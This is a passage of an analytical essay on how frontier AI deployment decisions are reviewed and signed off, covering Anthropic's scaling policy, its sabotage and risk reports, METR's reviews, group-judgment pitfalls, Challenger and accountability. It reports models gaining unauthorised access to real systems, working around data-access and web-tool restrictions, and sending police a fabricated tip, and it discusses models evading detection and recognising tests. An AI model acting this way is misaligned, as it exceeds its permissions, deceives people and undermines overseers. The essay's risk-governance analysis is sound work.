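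The most likely situation is a third one, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak or unknown protections. In that case, the policy requires no delay. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sums up the logic of marginal risk as "you should see the other guy". The criticism is fair, because every company can say this about the others, perhaps correctly, and then nobody slows down. Anthropic could answer that an unconditional promise is worth little if the company would abandon it under pressure, and that it must now admit in its reports when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are as bad. That admission is a real gain in candour. But a signatory who wants to stop may now have to win an argument about competitors, because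 they can no longer point to the rule in the old promise.

In April 2026, after readers had asked about the wording, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposes legislation. He still considers it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development itself, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The November decision shows that the company can hold back products without a rule requiring it. It is also easier to reverse than a promised pause, because the people who chose it can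 end it when they like.

### A first attempt at the argument

Earlier versions of the policy listed specific safeguards for each level of capability. Version 3 relies more on arguments that a model is safe. Anthropic had practised making such arguments in a pilot report published in October 2025, which was close to a safety case for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic claimed that the risk of either model acting in a way that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

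Anthropic argued mainly, with moderate confidence, that the models had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complicated sabotage unnoticed. The evidence included automated audits of the models' behaviour, a test by the outside evaluator Apollo Research, a small check for bias in favour of AI when handling news, and searches of the models' written reasoning for signs of deception.

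The hospital cart had two similar protections, its sensor and its low speed and weight. But the cart won't get faster, while AI models keep becoming more capable. The second half of Anthropic's argument therefore weakens with each generation, and the case for safety depends more on showing that the models have no dangerous goals, which is harder to test.

Anthropic had two groups review the report. Its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which was independent of the people who wrote the report but had the same information, wrote a critique. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, saw both redacted and unredacted drafts and could request information from many parts of the company. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out alongside the report. Sam Bowman, who co-wrote the report, said in his talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that both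 groups disagreed with some of the framing or details but agreed that the risk was very low.

Anthropic largely accepted the criticism. It wrote that more time might have resolved some of the disagreements, but that it was better to publish than to delay "to await consensus on potentially thorny empirical and conceptual questions". This was a good choice for a pilot because it let readers see the unresolved objections.

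However, the reviewers could not have changed the decision to release the models. Opus 4 had been on sale since May and Opus 4.1 since August, and the policy did not make either release depend on the report. If METR had found the argument hopeless, Anthropic would have faced the embarrassing question of whether to withdraw models it had already released.

Anthropic soon made such reports routine, for much the same reason it had protected Opus 4. By February 2026 it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and its assessments were becoming more subjective than it liked. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but still published a sabotage report, as it had promised to do for any frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

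### From "very low" to "low"

The first of the broader Risk Reports also appeared in February 2026, and METR was more critical of it. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." When METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of its review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the updated review. The criticism seems to have improved the report, but Opus 4.6 had been available for about three months by then.

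Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos. The company also raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

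The argument about misalignment consists of eight claims. Anthropic considers it unlikely that the models are very capable of acting undetected. It expects little harm from the faults it knows about, or from serious faults that appear only in certain circumstances, and thinks its protections would probably prevent either from causing a catastrophe. It also considers it very unlikely that a model has a severe, unnoticed fault that affects its behaviour in all circumstances, but thinks its protections are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if one does. A signatory should therefore ask mostly about the claim that such a fault is very unlikely.

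Anthropic bases that claim on four pieces of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, its analysis of how it trained these particular models, and its tests of their alignment. It concludes from each that such a fault is unlikely or somewhat unlikely, and from all four together that it is very unlikely. How far the combined conclusion is justified depends on whether the four could be wrong for the same reason.

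Suppose, using invented numbers, that experience with earlier models suggests a 10% chance of such a fault, and that each of the other three findings is half as likely if the fault exists as if it doesn't. If the three findings are independent, they reduce the odds of a fault from 1:9 to 1:72, a chance of about 1.4%. If they share a weakness and so count as only one finding, the chance is still above 5%. Anthropic lists some possible shared weaknesses among the report's limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

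The report also contains a review by Claude. A model can find errors in an argument, but this argument is about whether Claude can be trusted, so Claude's approval should count for very little.

METR reviewed the misalignment section too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" because they had only the internal report to go on. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. Reviewers who see only the report can find a bad inference but have little chance of finding a fact that Anthropic left out or did not know. The review appeared on 20 October, about two months after the report and three months after the date the report covers, so it could do much more to influence the next report than to influence any decision based on this one.

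### Just below a factor of two

The reviewers' most consequential disagreement with the August report was over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One way for Anthropic to cross its threshold for automated research is for AI to double the rate at which capabilities improve. Suppose computing power and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double speed would bring two years of gains, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

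On 8 July, a week before the date the August report covers, Anthropic amended this threshold so that it would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that AI might then only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, which would give less reason to expect runaway progress. The reasoning is sensible, but the change makes the threshold harder to cross.

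In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence was not false, but readers could not tell from it whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97.

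METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which METR treats as an early warning. METR had much better access for this review than for the one on misalignment. Even so, it cautions that much of the evidence can plausibly be read in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to weigh it as a whole.

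Since METR agreed that the risk was low, its disagreement gave Anthropic no strong reason to withdraw a model, but it could have changed the company's obligations. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review if a model has crossed the threshold and the report on it is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. Both of the remaining promises to delay also apply only if a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic had invited METR in anyway, so the disagreement mainly affected whether outside review was required or voluntary.

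A compulsory review might also come too late to affect a decision. Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who sign off on the decision, have normally made it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later. Finishing them before the two officers sign would help more.

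On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the policy requires an outside review only when a particular model crosses the threshold, so on a literal reading, Anthropic can announce that it has met the threshold without any model triggering the requirement.

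### What had not reached the signatories

A risk report can only cover incidents that somebody has noticed, however good its reviewers are. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

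Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth case. It dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Whoever approved Opus 4.6 for release in February could not have known that an early version had recently got into somebody's real systems. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out. The review found nothing else as serious.

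It did find less serious incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reports that Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data access and on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

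In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model as writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model had seen nobody, and it left the name and contact fields empty.

A false tip to the police is weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe, but any delay in finding such incidents matters to whoever signs a risk report. The January break-in took about seven months to discover, and by then the period that the August report covers had ended. The report claims that the expected harm from *known* misalignment is low, but this claim doesn't cover faults that nobody has found yet.

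The right remedy depends on the cause of the delay. If nobody notices an incident, the monitoring is too weak. If somebody notices it but the news isn't passed on, the fault lies in the reporting line, as it did with the message board at OpenAI. The January break-in apparently went unnoticed because the first search missed the transcripts. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the incidents on real websites by changing the tests themselves, cutting off live web access for internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but the signatories now learn less from the tests about how Claude behaves on real websites, where customers use it.

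A signatory can roughly estimate how many incidents they have not yet heard about by multiplying the rate of incidents by the average delay in reporting. If there are two incidents a month and news of each takes two months to arrive, signatories will not know about roughly four of them on the day they sign. With a delay of seven months, that number would be about fourteen. Signatories should therefore ask how long recent incidents took to reach them as well as how many there were.

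## How partial judgments can be combined into one decision

Whoever signs off on a deployment has to turn many people's findings into one yes or no. Knight and TSB collected signatures, Waymo's Safety Board weighs twelve results together, and OpenAI leaves the weighing to its chief executive. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies' safety frameworks tend to judge each risk separately, and that the rules for judging the total are often missing or left implicit. It is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model. Older industries sometimes use a weighted sum, or accept an increase in one risk if other risks fall by at least as much. These methods work best when the risks share a unit, such as deaths per year, but a small chance of helping someone build a biological weapon and a steady loss of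 privacy have no common unit.

### What eight signatures are worth

Suppose eight people each certify one part of a system, every part is necessary, and each person is right 95% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all eight will be right about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). For all eight to be right 95% of the time, each person would have to be right about 99.4% of the time. Each extra certificate here covers another part that could be wrong, so having more of them is not a reason for more confidence.

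Extra signatures help when several people check the same thing independently. Suppose a system has a fault, and each reviewer who investigates has an 80% chance of finding it. Three reviewers working independently would all miss it about 0.8% of the time. If they instead all read one report that has a 10% chance of omitting the fault, and each has an 80% chance of spotting it when it is included, they would all miss it about 11% of the time. Adding more reviewers of the same report could not bring that below 10%.

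| Reviewers | Chance that all miss the fault, investigating separately | Chance that all miss it, reading one report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 10.0% |

After the third reader, more signatures on the report add almost nothing. The money would be better spent sending one person to compare the report with the system. Knight's eight sub-certifications all rested on one set of reviews, so they belong nearer the right-hand column.

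Neither calculation covers faults between the parts, and usually nobody has signed off on those. Eight parts make 28 pairs. If each pair has a 1% chance of clashing, the chance that none clashes is 0.99²⁸, or about 75%, and the chance that all eight certificates are right *and* no pair clashes falls to about 50%. In a real system many pairs never interact, which lowers the risk, but some faults involve three parts at once.

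Overlapping evidence can also mislead a signatory when everyone below has reasoned correctly. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows a different exonerating fact. Suppose the odds start even and each fact doubles them in its own direction. Each person then thinks guilt twice as likely as innocence. Multiplying their odds as if the three opinions were independent gives 8 to 1 for guilt, because it counts the two incriminating facts three times. Counting each of the five facts once gives 2 to 1 for innocence.

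Four favourable opinions may all rest on the same test, and a signatory who receives only the conclusions cannot tell. Asking each person what evidence they relied on takes longer, but it reveals the overlap.

### When a majority accepts the reasons and rejects the result

Voting on the remaining disputes can leave a group contradicting itself, even though it seems fair. Suppose a company will release a model only if its safeguards against misuse work and its security is good enough to stop someone stealing the model. Three reviewers consider both questions.

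| | Do the misuse safeguards work? | Is security adequate? | Should we release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but as a group they hold that both conditions for release are met and that the company should not release. Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call its general form the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). In a more extreme example from the paper, three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that the loss of pay is bearable, yet all three employees oppose the purchase, each for a different reason.

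If each of the three reviewers is equally likely to give any of the four possible pairs of answers, this contradiction appears in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. List (2006), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, reports that the figure approaches 25% as the group grows. Real reviewers don't answer at random, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how often the contradiction would occur in a company.

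If the company votes on the two questions and bases its decision on the answers, it releases the model for coherent reasons that each have majority support, even though two of its three reviewers thought release was wrong. If it votes only on release, it holds the model back without a reason that most reviewers accept. This is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one, because the engineers need to know what to fix, and there is no majority for fixing either the safeguards or the security.

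The choice also affects how often the company makes each kind of mistake. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time on each question, and all their mistakes are independent. If the model is ready, voting on the questions approves it about 80% of the time and voting on release about 70%. If the safeguards work but security is inadequate, voting on the questions wrongly approves the model about 9% of the time, against 7% for voting on release. List shows more generally that when every condition has to be met, voting on the conclusion lets through fewer bad cases but blocks more good ones.

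The gap can become very large when people can tell that something is wrong but not what. List imagines a space agency's board judging whether a shuttle is safe, which requires every component to work. Seven of the board's ten experts believe there is a fault, but each suspects a different component. If the board votes on each component separately, it clears every suspect part by nine to one, but if it votes on the shuttle as a whole, it grounds it by seven to three. The testers who felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off were in much the same position as those seven experts, and would have had nothing to mark against the model on a checklist of named faults.

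Voting on the separate questions, unlike voting on release alone, also tempts people to misreport their views. Reviewer B thinks the safeguards work but opposes release because of the security. If B falsely votes against the safeguards too, that question fails by two to one and the model isn't released. List points out that if everyone cares mainly about the outcome and votes this way, the two procedures always give the same decision. But the company's record of reasons would be false, and its engineers might spend a month repairing safeguards that B never doubted.

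It therefore seems best to decide whether to go ahead by a vote on the release itself, and to collect views on the separate questions afterwards to guide repairs. This errs towards delay, which is right if a bad release does more harm than a late one.

List and Pettit prove that no procedure can always produce complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts any combination of consistent individual views, gives everyone equal weight, and settles every question by the same rule, looking only at the votes on that question. A group therefore has to give something up. It can encourage people to talk until their views converge, although they may not. It can treat some questions as premises, as in the vote on safeguards and security. Or it can require a larger majority, which for three linked questions means more than two-thirds. With three reviewers, that means unanimity, so the group in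 the table above would decide nothing, and in practice the model would stay unreleased.

Most companies let one person decide instead of weighting everyone's judgment equally. That person can at least be consistent, but can combine only what they have been told, usually in a meeting.

### What meetings leave out

In principle, a meeting lets engineers combine what one knows about the ledger with what another knows about the fraud filter. Psychologists test whether groups do this with a task called a hidden profile, in which the best choice is obvious from all the members' information together but not from what any one member knows.

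*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the classic experiment. Students in groups of four chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight attractive qualities, four neutral and four unattractive. B and C each had four attractive, eight neutral and four unattractive. In some groups, every member read all of this information. In the others, each member saw only two of A's eight attractive qualities, but all four unattractive ones. Each member saw a different two, so together the group still had all the information. The students also knew that their colleagues might have information they lacked.

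When everyone had read all the information, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. When the information was divided among the members, only 18% of the 38 groups did. Discussion often made things worse. In one version of the experiment, the descriptions favoured B, whom 61% of students preferred before the discussion and 75% preferred afterwards. After the discussion, students recalled more of the winner's good points, most of which they had already read, but they did not recall a significantly greater share of the bad points that colleagues could have told them about.

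This can happen without anyone hiding anything. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that one person knows comes up 30% of the time, and a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, and the facts everyone knows are the ones that shaped those preferences. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* adds that shared arguments are more likely to be repeated once raised, so they can seem better supported than they are.

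The finding has held up well. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was divided than when everyone had all of it. Larger groups talked for longer and spent a larger share of the discussion on what everyone already knew. *Quality of group decisions by board members* also reports from this analysis that groups tend to stick with whichever option most members preferred beforehand. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes added cash rewards in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, but groups still did worse than they would have done by guessing.

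The researchers make these experiments hard by dealing out the facts so that everyone starts with the wrong idea. In most real meetings, the shared facts probably point the right way. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's *Process gains in group decision making* found that groups did better than their members' average choice before the discussion, though worse than they could have done. So the experiments don't show that meetings are useless, but they do show that meetings work badly when the summary looks fine and one person knows of a problem it leaves out, which is when a go/no-go meeting matters most.

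But one person is seldom enough. Across all the versions of Stasser and Titus's experiment, 25 groups began with three members preferring one candidate and the fourth preferring another. The majority's choice won in 24 of those groups, and the fourth member's choice won in none. All seven groups that found the hidden best candidate had started with at least two members who favoured that candidate. The leaders who handled OpenAI's July crash did not have even one such person, because none of them knew about the agents' message board.

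### The launch of Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap, and the launch followed a freezing night.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had foreseen this. On the evening before the launch, they held a teleconference with managers from the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA responsible for the boosters. They recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far, after which they had found the worst leakage past a seal. Marshall's managers challenged the link with cold because the engineers had also found leakage after a launch at 75°F (24°C). Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers,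 could not quantify the danger and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness".

Thiokol asked for a break to talk privately. One of its executives told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend launching, without polling the engineers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a vice-president in Utah signed and faxed it. The two most senior NASA officials in the launch decision, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, later testified that nobody had told them about the engineers' objection.

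Boisjoly told the presidential commission investigating the accident that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to show that it was unsafe.

They might have made a better case with data that NASA and Thiokol already had. The discussion had concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and those had taken place at both low and high temperatures. Nobody had set them beside the flights without damage. In 1989 three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, did this for all 23 earlier flights whose boosters had been recovered:

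| Temperature at the joint | Flights | Flights with heat damage to these seals |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F (18°C) | 4 | 4 |
| 65°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. The link to temperature becomes apparent only when the damaged flights are compared with the undamaged ones, almost all of which were warm.

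Dalal and his colleagues then fitted a curve relating temperature to the probability *p* that a given seal would show damage, roughly log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*, where *t* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. At 31°F, their figure for the launch, *p* is about 0.82, so they would have expected damage to about five of the six main seals in these joints. Allowing for the fact that damage did not always lead to disaster, they estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic failure at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. The 13% figure is shaky because it extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest previous launch. But the lack of experience at such low temperatures was itself a reason not to launch, and the contrast between warm and cold flights is clear without the curve.

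The estimate also shows why the burden of proof mattered so much. Even if the engineers had known the 13% figure, they could not have proved that the launch would probably fail. Nobody could have proved it safe either, since even a mild day carried some risk. The useful question was whether anyone had a good enough reason to accept an extra chance of disaster of about one in nine instead of waiting a few days for warmer weather. When the evidence is unclear, whoever has to prove something usually loses, so an organisation should decide beforehand which mistake it would rather make.

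In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which introduced the idea of normalisation of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that Marshall's managers followed the rules. She disputes the view that they knew the danger and broke the rules to keep to the schedule. They thought the teleconference had settled a technical question at their own level, and the rules didn't require them to report it higher up. The engineers had seen damaged seals for years and had repeatedly judged the risk acceptable, based on tests and calculations. Marshall also routinely attacked contractors' arguments and demanded numbers, and this time the contractor was arguing for delay.

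Vaughan's account explains why so many people with nothing to gain from a disaster went along with the decision better than deliberate wrongdoing does. It is also more worrying, because following the rules more strictly would not have saved the crew. It leaves less excuse for the organisation that wrote the rules, which allowed a recommendation against launching from the people who built the rocket to stop two levels below the person who gave the final approval.

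### Remedies that the evidence supports

Putting dissent in writing would have solved part of this. If Thiokol's original recommendation had been attached to the new one, Aldrich and Moore would have known about the disagreement and could have asked about it. NASA did record dissent in June 2006, when its chief engineer and its head of safety both wrote "no-go" for a flight of the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and gave his reasons, including that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. They accepted his decision without appealing, and Discovery returned safely. Griffin knew their objections when he made the decision, although one safe flight doesn't prove he was right.

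The experiments suggest that before a meeting, people should write down both what they know and what they conclude from it. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much of the unshared information they discussed, so a good agenda would start with a list of facts that only one person holds.

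People can miss the best option even when they have all the facts. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people misleading partial information and then a written discussion containing all of the information. Most still failed to find it, because they rated information more highly if it fitted what they already thought. At least one of the people deciding should therefore read the evidence before hearing the recommendation. Appointing someone to argue against the favoured option can also help. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more ill feeling. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit shrinks when the best option is harder to find. The appointed critic also can't supply a fact that only someone else knows.

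A named integrator could look for faults between the parts and trace which approvals rest on the same test. None of the experiments tests this role directly, so the case for it rests mainly on arithmetic. Eight teams form 28 pairs, and no team has a reason to consider more than its own seven. The obvious risk is that everyone else stops looking because the integrator is there, much as an apparent second check on the Nimrod made a third seem unnecessary. Requiring the integrator to list the pairs nobody had examined would help the signatory see what was missing.

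Setting stop rules in advance avoids arguments about them just before deployment. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, complained during the teleconference that Thiokol was inventing a new launch condition the night before a launch. His complaint was partly reasonable, and a temperature limit agreed a year earlier would have answered it. But stop rules also need a sound procedure for waiving them. After seal damage on a flight in 1985, Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches, which Mulloy then waived for six flights in a row. Vaughan notes that waivers were a normal part of the rules, used for risks that engineers had analysed and accepted. Aldrich and Moore knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. A company that sets stop rules should require someone outside the project to approve each waiver, and the signatory should see how many there have been.

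Structured expert estimates might have turned Boisjoly's worry into a probability that Marshall's managers could weigh. In the usual procedure, experts each write down a probability in private, compare their reasons, and revise their figures separately before someone combines them. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The shuttles eventually flew 135 times and NASA lost two, or about 1 in 68. The gap between the estimates would have been hard to ignore if anyone had put them on one page before a launch. Averaging them would have been the wrong response. The ordinary average of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 200 and the geometric average is about 1 in 3,200, but managers couldn't have learned from either figure why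 the two groups disagreed.

Probabilities also make the discursive dilemma less severe, because a vote treats a bare majority of doubtful people as a firm yes. Suppose the three reviewers put the chance that the misuse safeguards work at 90%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that security is adequate at 90%, 40% and 80%. A majority would vote that each condition holds. But the average for each is 70%, and if the two are independent, the chance that both hold is only 49%. Calculating each reviewer's own figure for both conditions first and then averaging gives 48%. The order of the steps hardly matters here, and either result is a poor basis for a release. Ziosi and colleagues warn, however, that numbers can hide uncertainty and suggest a precision that nobody has. Each estimate should therefore come with its reasons, which would also reveal any fact that the experts had all counted.

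The other remedies combine knowledge that people already have, while staged release produces new knowledge. If a fault appears once in every 1,000 uses, a trial of 3,000 uses has a 95% chance of revealing it, even if nobody thought to look for it and it lies between two parts that both passed their tests. Staged release suits software updates and driverless cars better than crewed rockets, and it doesn't suit publishing a model's weights, which can't be undone. For an AI model, the first stage is normally use inside the company. Ziosi and colleagues cite research suggesting that internal rules for approving that stage may be largely absent, although the most advanced systems often start there. The company also learns nothing from a strange result if the person who sees it doesn't recognise that it's strange. Before the trial starts, the company should decide who will read the results and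 how many failures will end the trial.

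## Who answers for a decision made by many people

After TSB's migration failed, almost everyone involved could point to somebody else. The directors had relied on their executives, who had relied on a summary of a test that TSB's staff had cut down at the supplier's suggestion. This makes it hard to say whose fault the failure was. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the same difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

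In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making the problem worse. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she wrote with three others, returns to the argument. A software company may have nobody in charge of every development decision. Separate teams write the parts and borrow code from outsiders, the finished program depends on other programs, and the fault may lie in the hardware. The person whose action sets off a failure often did not make the decision behind it. At Knight, a technician missed a server, which mattered only because other engineers had moved a counter seven years earlier.

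Machine learning involves still more people. Some choose the data, while others define the task, train the model or monitor it in use, and many companies start from a model that another company trained. If the result harms someone, the original developer can say the model was never meant for that use, and the company that adapted it can say nobody told them that. Cooper and colleagues think tracing such harms is technically difficult but possible.

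### Blaming the person at the top

The simplest answer is to hold the most senior officer responsible for whatever the organisation does, regardless of what that officer knew. Investigators then don't have to reconstruct who told whom what, and the officer has a reason to look for bad news. But Thompson argued in 1980 that this distorts the idea of responsibility, which should depend on what people did and could have done.

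The officer also often faces no consequences. Thompson complains in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that people "take responsibility" without suffering any. When a trade magazine called Thomas Joyce accountable for Knight's near-collapse, it was giving him an award. But an executive who will lose their job over any serious fault, however careful they have been, has a strong reason to hide faults.

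Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Officers can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Knight's chief executive could not have predicted that a technician would miss one server. But after the firm's costly error with test data, a careful signatory would have asked which other systems could fail in a similar way. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, under which the PRA fined Carlos Abarca of TSB, takes roughly this approach by judging managers on whether they took reasonable steps.

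### Adding up everyone's share

Holding people responsible for their own contributions seems fairer, and Thompson thinks investigators could take this much further than they usually do. On the standard view, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

In a large organisation, people can often say that the same thing would have happened without them. Suppose nine directors vote seven to two to release a product that then injures people. Five votes would have been enough, so each of the seven can truthfully say that their vote made no difference. Thompson points out that if this excuse clears one of them, it clears them all, and then nobody is responsible for the release. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had nothing else been sufficient. Each of the seven votes would have been decisive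 if two of the other six had been no votes, so all seven directors contributed.

"I had no choice" is usually a weak excuse too, because it tends to mean that the alternatives were unpleasant. TSB's directors could have chosen to delay, though it would have been expensive. Responsibility is also easier to assign when the outcome is described narrowly. No single person caused TSB's failed migration, but particular people agreed to test only one data centre and did not report it.

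Even a thorough investigation leaves some harm that no individual can answer for, because the harm is often out of proportion to anything one person did wrong. Abarca's fine came to about £1 for every £4,500 that the failure cost TSB. Nobody could reasonably have held him responsible for the rest, and similar fines for a dozen colleagues would still have covered only a tiny fraction of the loss.

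Investigators sometimes avoid singling out individuals. The commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 said its aim was not to assign individual blame. One of its chairs later said that if the report had criticised a named official, the newspapers would have written about nothing else. Thompson thinks leaving individuals out weakened the commission's recommendations. Its report says that information "was not shared", but a reformer can't tell from that whose job to change. Fixing an organisation requires knowing who made which decisions and what else they could have done, even if nobody intends to punish them. OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face incident has the same weakness, since it does not identify who decided to restart the tests.

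### Treating the organisation as responsible

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) that an organisation can itself deserve blame. To deserve it, the organisation must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge its options, and be able to act on that judgement. A company with a board, staff who gather evidence, and procedures for reaching decisions can meet all three conditions.

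Pettit's argument draws on the discursive dilemma, in which a company can release a model that two of its three reviewers oppose. It would be odd to blame those two for a judgement they rejected, and even odder to blame only the third. The judgement is the company's, though the people who chose the decision procedure also bear some responsibility.

Pettit begins with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found that a "disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom. But under English law at the time, a court could convict a company of manslaughter only if a senior individual was also guilty, and the prosecution collapsed. If courts can blame only individuals, an organisation can arrange its affairs so that nobody in it is ever guilty enough to convict. A 2007 Act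 of Parliament went some way towards Pettit's view by letting courts consider how senior managers had organised a company's activities.

Thompson is impatient with the question of whether an organisation is a moral agent, because a government can fine one either way. He objects to blaming only the organisation, because real people always bear the penalty and they may be the wrong ones. Shareholders who had never heard of Power Peg bore Knight's fine, while everyone who had signed a certificate escaped a penalty. Pettit would not excuse the signatories, since he thinks people remain responsible for what they do on a company's behalf. The two views are compatible in practice. A regulator can fine the company for the blame that no individual can fairly bear and still pursue individuals for their own failures, as the PRA did at TSB.

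### Giving someone charge of the structure

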